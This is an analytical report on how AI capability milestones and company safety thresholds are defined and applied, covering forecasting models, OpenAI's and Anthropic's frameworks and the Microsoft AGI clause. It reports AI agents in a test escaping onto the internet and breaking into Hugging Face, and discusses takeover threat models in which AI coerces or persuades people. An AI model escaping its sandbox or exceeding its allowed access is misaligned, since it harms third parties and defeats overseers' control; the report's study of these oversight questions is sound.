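A fixed score suits bets and contracts because anyone can check it, but it is hard to know which score corresponds to the ability people care about. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, splits the arrival of a "superhuman coder" into two questions: what time horizon and reliability such a system would need on METR's tasks, and when AI would reach them. METR's measurements help with the second question, but the first is mostly guesswork. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough to automate coding or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project wasn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

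The score can also depend on how the time horizon is defined. Redwood Research put the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks at somewhere between a month and several years. A commenter suggested instead imagining an unlimited supply of people doing the job in shifts and asking how long each would have to stay on it. Redwood's writer agreed that the horizon might then be only a few days, because good tests split such work into small repairs. Agents could therefore have passed a one-month milestone under one definition and be far from it under the other, even if everyone agreed about what the agents did.

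A model's horizon can fall when the model improves. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of short tasks and 55% of long ones. The curve METR fits to these results slopes gently and reaches 50% only at a very long task length. If the model's success on short tasks rises to 95%, the curve gets steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Kokotajlo guesses that this makes little difference in practice, though it could matter for a model close to a threshold.

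### Comparisons with people

When a milestone is defined by comparison with humans, their performance sets the required score. But the standard can shift without anyone noticing. As Kokotajlo understands it, the people whose times were used for METR's longer tasks tended to be more skilled, so matching the human baseline may be a higher standard for eight-hour tasks than for ten-minute ones.

An AI may also match people on selected tasks without being able to replace them. Epoch AI raised this problem with GDPval, and it could arise in AI research too. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. These results are weaker evidence than they sound, because the tasks had answers that evaluators could verify, and researchers probably need taste most when nobody will know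 the answer for months.

Some milestones compare an AI with people who don't exist. One definition of a superhuman coder required an AI to match a company with 30 times its actual number of programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. This standard is coherent, but no one can assemble such a company to compare with the AI.

### Human-removal tests

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a human-removal test for its main milestone, the *automated coder*. AI reaches this level when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The test covers everything the engineers do, including work that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. An AI that writes excellent code but can't work out what the company needs fails the test.

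No company will dismiss all its engineers to find out, so people have to estimate the result. They may overlook the same work that a benchmark would miss.

The answer also depends on the details of the imaginary dismissal. If everybody left on Friday, Monday's output would reflect missing passwords and half-finished plans as well as the AI's ability. Redwood Research's version for physical industry allows a short period of adaptation. Its version for AI research removes everyone at the company who can program or has done machine-learning research, so a manager who used to be an engineer couldn't step in. It also specifies that the company without modern AI would have the AI of 2020.

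### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three levels that AI could reach in any industry. Let *B* be the industry's output when people and machines work together, *P* the output of people alone, and *M* the output of machines alone.

| Level | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *M* > 0 | The machines can produce something by themselves |
| Parity | *M* > *P* | Losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people |
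| Supremacy | *M* > *B* | Output would rise if the people left |

Machines can do most of the work in an industry and still be unable to run it without people. Farming, for example, hasn't reached adequacy. If nobody could do farm work, the tractors and harvesters would stand still and people would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000. Yet Cotra thinks yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to work without machines. The two losses add up to more than 100% because farmers and machines depend on each other.

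Chess is past supremacy, because someone who wanted to win as many games as possible on a given budget would use computers alone. A person paired with a computer can draw by accepting its every move, but then the person only adds to the cost.

Parity is a weaker milestone than it may sound. Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of progress with people and AI together, 10 with people alone and 11 with AI alone. AI has reached parity, but dismissing the people would cut the company's progress by 89%. Cotra expects people to still be better at many important subtasks when AI first reaches parity.

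Her earlier definition of full automation, a slowdown of less than 25% without technical staff, requires *M* to be more than 75 in this example. She meant it to describe systems somewhat better than parity, and she points out that a different number would make the milestone more or less extreme. Nothing important changes for the company when the slowdown falls from 26% to 24%. The 25% line also doesn't strictly guarantee parity. If people alone could make 80 units and AI alone 76, the company would meet the definition but still be better off keeping the people than the AI.

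### The six milestones

Cotra applies the three levels to AI research and AI production, the two industries she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers chips, chip factories and their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. Redwood Research reports her median dates for the two parity milestones, and the other timings come from her own description.

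| Milestone | What AI could do without people | Cotra's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | Make some progress, however slowly | Within a couple of years, possibly already |
| AI research parity | Make more progress than people could without AI | Early 2030 |
| AI research supremacy | Make more progress than it would with people's help | Within a year of research parity |
| AI production adequacy | Keep at least some production going | After research supremacy |
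| AI production parity | Produce more than people could without AI | Mid-2032 |
| AI production supremacy | Produce more than it would with people's help | After production parity |

Cotra expects the steps after research parity to come quickly because AI companies would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. She expects the resulting systems to learn new skills, including how to operate robots and run mines, from far less data. After that, production would mainly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. This is the most speculative part of the forecast because it assumes progress in software carries over to physical work. Redwood's medians are later, at early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also requires AI to be good at winning wars.

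Redwood warns against treating the gap between two forecast dates as the expected wait between the milestones. The two and a half years between Cotra's dates for research parity and production parity, for example, may not be the wait she expects. Redwood's own medians for research parity and for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks are about three and a half years apart, but it expects a typical wait of only about 1.75 years if research parity arrives before 2035. Each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances accumulate and push the later median further out.

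AI could become adequate at AI research without anyone noticing. Cotra guesses that if agents took over today, they would get catastrophically stuck and research would stop within weeks, but she isn't sure. Agents can already run for a long time, instruct other agents and leave one another notes. Tens of thousands of them might advance the field a little over several years, even while writing a lot of horrendous code. No company would hand over its research to find out, because barely adequate AI would be a terrible replacement for its staff. AI would therefore have passed the adequacy milestone long before a handover looked sensible.

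### A self-sufficient AI population

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes another milestone that combines research and production. She defines a *self-sufficient AI population* as AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would first have to keep the power on and replace whatever broke. They might make room for more copies by shrinking their software, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build places to house them. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

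This milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots, but it could still fail if everyone died before building the robots. Cotra calls this dependence "a feature rather than a bug". She expects chipmakers and AI companies to automate their operations as soon as AI can handle the work, with regulation, culture and physical obstacles delaying this by a couple of years at most. If others disagree, she wants their forecasts to show it.

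The definition suits her purpose, which is to study whether AI could take over the world, because AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would be destroying themselves too. It's less suitable for tracking capability. If there were no self-sufficient AI population by 2036, forecasters would still have to work out whether the AI wasn't good enough or people hadn't built the robots.

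Cotra thinks AI could reach this milestone within five years of January 2026 and probably will within ten. She expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody knows whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable.

### Lee's objections

In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about the physical part. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years, and a 10–20% chance that it never does.

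He doubts that robots have good enough bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Cotra thinks the main problem is that current robots have bad "brains", which better AI could fix. This disagreement matters a great deal for the date, because software can spread to existing robots much faster than factories can build new ones.

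Even a capable robot may cost too much to maintain. Lee describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He also cites Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he visited six years earlier. He expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't, although the company has grown a lot. Anthropic also found that robots can rarely compete with people on cost.

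The number of robots also matters. Lee expects it will take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Cotra mentions current production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If that doubled every year, it would pass a million a year in under seven years and 100 million in about thirteen. Yearly doubling therefore fits her ten-year forecast if a few million robots are enough, but not if hundreds of millions are needed. The early trend is limited evidence of future growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than doubling from 500,000, and that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Still, production is growing faster than it did for many products at a similar stage.

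Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work because it's profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

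His most interesting objection is that the last 1% of each job could still require millions of workers or more. A company can often automate 99% of a task with a cheap, specialised machine and pay a person to do the rest. One person can't do the rest of every task, because someone at a mine in Chile can't also crawl under a house to connect a cable. On this view, an economy might be almost fully automated but still far from self-sufficient.

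Cotra therefore wants to track how many people AI still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI planning a takeover might manage with people it had coerced or persuaded. Lee agrees that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he thinks it would need far more than a thousand. This count seems more useful than the full milestone because people could use it to spot danger well before it reached zero.

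### How far the choice moves a date

If a measure doubles at a steady rate, multiplying the threshold by a given factor always delays the milestone by the same amount of time. The table shows this delay for METR's time horizon, using its recent doubling time of four months and its longer-run doubling time of seven months.

| Increase in the threshold | Delay at 4 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
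|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 11 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,200 times | 41 months | 72 months |

The last row is the distance between Kokotajlo's two possibilities for automating coding, one month and 100 years.

In the spring of 2026 he cut the 80% time horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project attributes the cut to how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. The judgment may be sound, but it lowers the threshold, and a reader who saw only the new date could mistake that for faster progress.

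His median moved by more, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour, three working years are between 12 and 13 doublings away, so cutting a month and a half from each brings the date forward by about 19 months. This calculation overstates the combined change because his model also lets progress speed up or slow down.

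The shape of the curve can matter even more. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa complains that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the right setting.

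By August, the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, uplift would reach 20 in about 21 months and 32, the threshold in the group's full model, in about 25, so the choice between these thresholds moves the date by only about four months.

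But the starting point is much less certain. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of 4, which would put the threshold of 20 13 months away. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would put the threshold 44 months away. The group's new metric is easier to interpret than the score it replaced, but harder to measure.

The forecasters were somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue all led to similar dates. However, they admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. The similar dates would be more convincing evidence if different people had chosen the inputs.

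Milestones stated as percentages involve similar choices, which are easy to miss. Kwa forecasts 99% automation of AI research because automation never reaches 100% in his model. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve, on which each tenfold cut in the remaining human work requires roughly the same amount of progress. Going from 90% to 99% would take a little over two and a half years, and going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as long again, if growth stayed at his early 2026 rates and progress led to automation at the middle of his range of speeds.

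### When a line marks a real change

Most points on a smooth curve are no more important than their neighbours. A threshold can still mark a real change if something else changes abruptly when AI reaches it. For example, a small gain in reliability at the break-even point can turn an agent that wastes time into one that saves it.

Removing the last human step can speed up research more than making the agent faster. Suppose an agent finishes an experiment in an hour, but a researcher approves the next one only once each morning. The team runs one experiment a day. Doubling the agent's speed doesn't change that, but removing the approval allows 24 a day.

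*Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing, describes this limit. If AI makes a share *f* of the work almost instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets done 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is 10 times as fast at 90%, 100 times at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum discussion of AI 2027, points out that activities that make up 1% of AI research can cap the speed-up at 100 times if AI doesn't help with them. Choosing experiments very well could partly compensate. Once no human steps remain, something else limits the speed-up, probably computing power.

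An average can hide such a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after an American database of occupations, lists over sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. The tasks still rated 0 may be a better guide to the remaining limit than the average rating.

Whether the last step deserves its own milestone depends on the purpose. In most of the simulations by METR's Kwa, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 even though people never leave the process entirely, so their leaving would be too late a milestone for somebody preparing for fast progress. But for Cotra's question about extinction, it matters a lot whether AI still needs people.

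Feedback loops can also create a real dividing line. If AI improves AI research, each doubling of research speed may take less or more time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes *b* times as long as the last. When *b* is 0.7, infinitely many doublings would fit into 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20 months, so physical limits would have to stop the process. When *b* is 1.2, the tenth doubling alone takes about 31 months. A small change in *b* around 1 therefore determines whether the doublings speed up or slow down.

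The AI Futures Project estimated *b* for the period after AI has fully automated AI research, counting only improvements in research taste. The value of *b* depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the group's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of its simulations the doublings get faster. More computing power would speed up both cases. A milestone such as "AI has replaced every AI researcher" would mark the start of this process but wouldn't show whether the doublings will get faster or slower, and observers might need to see several before they could tell.

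## Thresholds that trigger action

A forecaster who moves a threshold loses little except credibility. When safeguards or money depend on the threshold, moving it leaves somebody worse off, so people care who decides that AI has crossed it. For years, OpenAI could have escaped part of its contract with Microsoft by declaring AGI, which gave it a reason to declare early. A company that has promised to slow down when its models become dangerous has a reason to put off finding out that they are. Most of these thresholds leave a lot to judgment, so such incentives can shift the date even when everyone is honest.

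### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what it promises to do about them. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the *High* level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the *Critical* level if it creates a new kind of danger.

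| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering or synthesis itself when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
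| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. For a Critical model, it also promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so it has considerable influence over how long the halt lasts.

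The fixed years in the table are useful. If OpenAI compared each new model with the tools available a month earlier, each might look like a small step, and a series of these steps could give novices a great deal of help without any single model crossing the threshold.

OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance. It uses the best harness available and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker would try to get around refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If doubts remain, it can bring in experts or commission outside studies. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so no single score decides the outcome. This allows its staff to disregard a flawed test, but also makes it possible for them to rationalize ignoring a result they don't like.

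The list of thresholds can change. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion, which OpenAI thought didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. It also split an older category, model autonomy, into three, of which only self-improvement has High and Critical levels. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise.

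### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use such a weapon. The policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. It had two for AI research, and the lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

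Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold is closer to what people fear than a list of exploits would be, but testers can't observe expected harm, so they have to estimate who would attack, how often and with what success. The framework also has two thresholds for AI research. A model crosses the first if it substantially accelerates AI progress beyond its historical rate, and the second if it can fully automate, at a comparable cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms.

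Google DeepMind sets an alert line that a model should reach before the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert line for cyber in 2025, though the company judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. An alert line lets a company start preparing without having to claim that its model is already dangerous.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test used a previously unknown flaw to escape onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High in cybersecurity capability, the level below Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if such an attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported the view that the Critical threshold might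 require a more severe class of flaw than the one the agents used, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

Both readings are defensible. One break-in doesn't show that a model can exploit flaws of all severity levels in many systems, so it doesn't meet the first condition for Critical. The second condition doesn't include the word "many", and whether the attack met it depends on how well protected Hugging Face was and how much of the strategy the agents devised themselves.

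On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from early tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, which wasn't involved in the attack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with stricter controls. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet these controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

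By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's run of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it put together a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while working on them it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

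Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a web page away from the rest of the computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model and, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released it on 3 September.

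The evidence still doesn't exactly match the threshold's wording, which requires "many" critical systems, because the published examples mainly concern browser software and one operating system. OpenAI's inference seems reasonable, since a model that succeeds against two well-protected systems can probably succeed against others. But the wording would also have allowed a company that wanted to delay declaring the threshold met to insist on testing ten more systems first.

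### How much proof to require

The right amount of proof depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, and suppose that missing a real crossing costs *L* times as much as a false alarm. The company should act as if the model has crossed when *pL* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *L*)

If missing a crossing is as bad as acting on a false alarm, the company should act once a crossing is more likely than not. If a miss is 19 times as bad, it should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 5%. When a miss would be disastrous, it is sensible to act if a crossing can't be ruled out. A stricter standard, that the crossing has been shown, suits a claim that other people will rely on as fact.

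OpenAI used the first standard for its internal controls and the second for the public label, so the two dates were 25 days apart. Anthropic had similarly applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without claiming that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, because it couldn't rule out that it had.

When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If staff had to prove a breach before pausing anything, an agent could do a lot of damage while they investigated.

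### What the Astra threshold changed

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. But the company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, not after the finding about Astra, so the accident may have slowed OpenAI more than the threshold did.

Restricting one model also moved work to others. In the week after 7 August, the computing power that OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply the total fell by only about 2%. A threshold for a single model can therefore work as intended but have little effect on how much a company trains.

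A Critical label doesn't forbid release either, if OpenAI considers the safeguards sufficient. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past Astra's own refusals and would have to be stopped by OpenAI's other safeguards. OpenAI at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security.

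In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it still described a revision as future work, and two weeks later it applied the 2025 wording to Astra. OpenAI had written the promise for a model it didn't yet have, and had to work out much of the response in the weeks when it needed one.

### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

Automated AI research is harder to measure than hacking, because a working exploit is easier to recognise than a faster research programme. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several measures of automated AI research, which can seem to conflict.

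In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman set a target of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition deserves a close look because OpenAI chose it, the target and the measurements, and announced success in the month it had promised.

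The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that "can" do such tasks might do them nine times in ten or once in five. The words "under human direction" also allow a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and those tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition. The claim can therefore be true even if researchers spend much of the day steering their AI interns. Unlike Cotra's research milestones, it doesn't require the AI to work without people.

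OpenAI also reports that its research organisation gets 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all day and finds nothing adds as much to this figure as one that solves the problem in the same time.

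Changes in how researchers get technical help are better evidence that agents are useful. Several teams held sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still only a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. This suggests that agents are removing some of the drudgery from research while people continue to decide what to study.

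The announcement had no automatic consequences, because "intern" isn't a level in the Preparedness Framework. The nearest level is High self-improvement, which compares AI to a mid-career engineer, and OpenAI didn't explain how an intern relates to that. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in a separate post that weekend.

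### Anthropic's index and the doubled-pace test

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, and how independently. At level AL4, Claude leads a piece of work under human supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development at this level had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

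Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A consistently generous rater would inflate the 26% figure but could still get the direction of the change right. The increase is probably too large for a modest bias to explain, but "leads" is vague, and human raters might well disagree about what it means.

Anthropic also has a test of the overall effect, which is whether the pace of AI progress has sustainably doubled. It had not found that this test was met. That is consistent with Claude leading a quarter of the work because, by Amdahl's law, the work that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. Suppose the index matches the share of working time, and Claude does its 26% almost instantly while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then goes only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast.

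Part of that other work has become a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude writes more code, Anthropic has to wait for people to review it. Computing power also limits the pace, because writing code faster doesn't shorten a training run that needs a month on the available chips. Anthropic could therefore double its code output without getting a new model any sooner.

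Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic thinks public benchmarks like this one reveal a lot about what AI can do, but not how much it speeds up AI development.

| Measure | What it shows | Result |
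|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | AI can do some well-defined tasks with direction | Declared on 6 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Claude leads a share of the work under supervision | 26% in August 2026 |
| Anthropic's doubled-pace test | AI progress as a whole goes twice as fast, and stays there | Not found met |

All three results can be right. The first two help show whether AI is useful to researchers. The third is more relevant to the concern that progress will outrun safeguards, but it is also likely to come last.

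### Is a fivefold speed-up too late?

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires a much larger acceleration than Anthropic's test. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold comes too late, because about three years of progress could accumulate before OpenAI had to act. That figure is roughly right, since seven months of work at five times the 2024 pace produces 35 months of progress, compared with 14 at double the 2024 pace.

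OpenAI's threshold can also be met by a superhuman research-scientist agent, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. This condition might well be met first, but OpenAI gives no test for it, so a company under pressure to continue could keep claiming that its agent was not yet superhuman. The fivefold condition is also imprecise. OpenAI cites the improvement from its model o1 to o3 as an example of one generation, but does not explain how to recognise an equally large improvement between other models or specify how many months "several months" means.

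The post proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. That would be clearer and probably take effect earlier. But two working months is about 320 hours, far beyond what METR could reliably measure for much of 2026. The proposal would also need a rule for which tasks count, because horizons differ so much between kinds of work. An independent body would help with the incentives, but it would still need tasks long enough to measure a two-month horizon.

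### The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause

The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI an incentive to announce a milestone rather than delay it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to July 2019, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment. OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system. According to VentureBeat, the board had six members when OpenAI described the arrangement, so a handful of people would have applied the charter's loose definition to a contract worth billions.

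OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial test in 2023. The Information, citing documents that OpenAI gave investors, reported that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder notes that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. The test would therefore have protected Microsoft against an early declaration of AGI, even though profit is a weak measure of intelligence. The companies could still have disagreed about whether the test was met, because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, and someone would have had to judge that before they did.

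By 2025 the two companies disagreed about how close the milestone was, and each held the view that suited its interest in the contract. According to a press report relayed by OODA Loop, OpenAI executives, including Altman, believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical. Microsoft wanted the clause removed and, according to The Decoder, was withholding its approval of OpenAI's restructuring to achieve this.

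In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft compromised. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI could previously make that decision alone. The companies also reduced the consequences of a declaration by letting Microsoft use OpenAI's models through 2032, including any developed after AGI. In February 2026, a joint statement confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it hadn't changed. The companies amended the agreement again two months later.

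| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Customers' access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

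OpenAI (2026) describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say so explicitly, but the main terms that had depended on AGI now have other conditions or none. The arrangement that Scientific American described is therefore out of date, and settling those payments no longer requires working out how a panel would recognise AGI.

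Microsoft and OpenAI tried a board vote, a sum of money and a panel of experts as thresholds, but in the end they mostly used calendar dates. Dates were enough because the companies mainly needed to know when the payments would stop. A safety threshold is harder to replace with a date because a dangerous model may arrive years before or after anyone expects it.

### Who certifies a crossing

OpenAI still makes the decisions about its safety thresholds. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board provides oversight. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and report possible violations, but the framework doesn't give outsiders a vote.

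Outsiders test some models. For GPT-5.5, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined biology and cyber, SecureBio examined biology, and the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular examined cyber. Nobody outside OpenAI evaluated self-improvement. This is a serious gap because the evidence on research automation comes mostly from OpenAI's private records of what its staff and agents do. An outside tester with only the public model can check whether it can attack a browser, but not whether OpenAI's research has doubled in speed.

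OpenAI promises independent testing only if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are "available and feasible". When it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, it said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations. Such testers can act as a check on a company by publishing findings that embarrass it, but they can't assign the capability level.

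Law adds a second set of definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers legal duties that can depend on how much computing power went into a model. The separate Preparedness Framework doesn't use those legal cut-offs and may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore come under legal rules without reaching High, or reach a level in the Preparedness Framework that the law doesn't mention.

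OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Outsiders could then compare figures, such as how often people have to step in, and notice if a company changed how it counted them. They would still need access to some of the underlying records to check the figures.

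## Writing criteria that can be settled

Better access to AI companies' records wouldn't settle every dispute about milestones. OpenAI's definition of a research intern has no success rate, so two outsiders could read the same records and still disagree about whether AI had met it. *Resolution criteria* are the rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. To get an answer both sides will accept, people have to write these rules before they know the result.

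### Ten decisions to make beforehand

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| System | The model version, harness and settings, and whether one system must do everything |
| Tasks | Where they come from, who picks them, and whether developers could have seen them |
| Human baseline | Which people, with which tools, in which year |
| Success rate | The share of tasks, the number of tasks and the number of attempts |
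| Permitted help | What a person may do before, during and after the run |
| Cost limit | The most a tester may spend on each task, including failed attempts |
| Cheating | What counts, and whether it costs the agent one task or the whole result |
| Judge | Who decides, and on what evidence |
| Deadline | The last date for the system to exist, and the last date for a ruling |
| Ambiguous cases | What happens if a task is faulty, the judges split or nobody runs the test |

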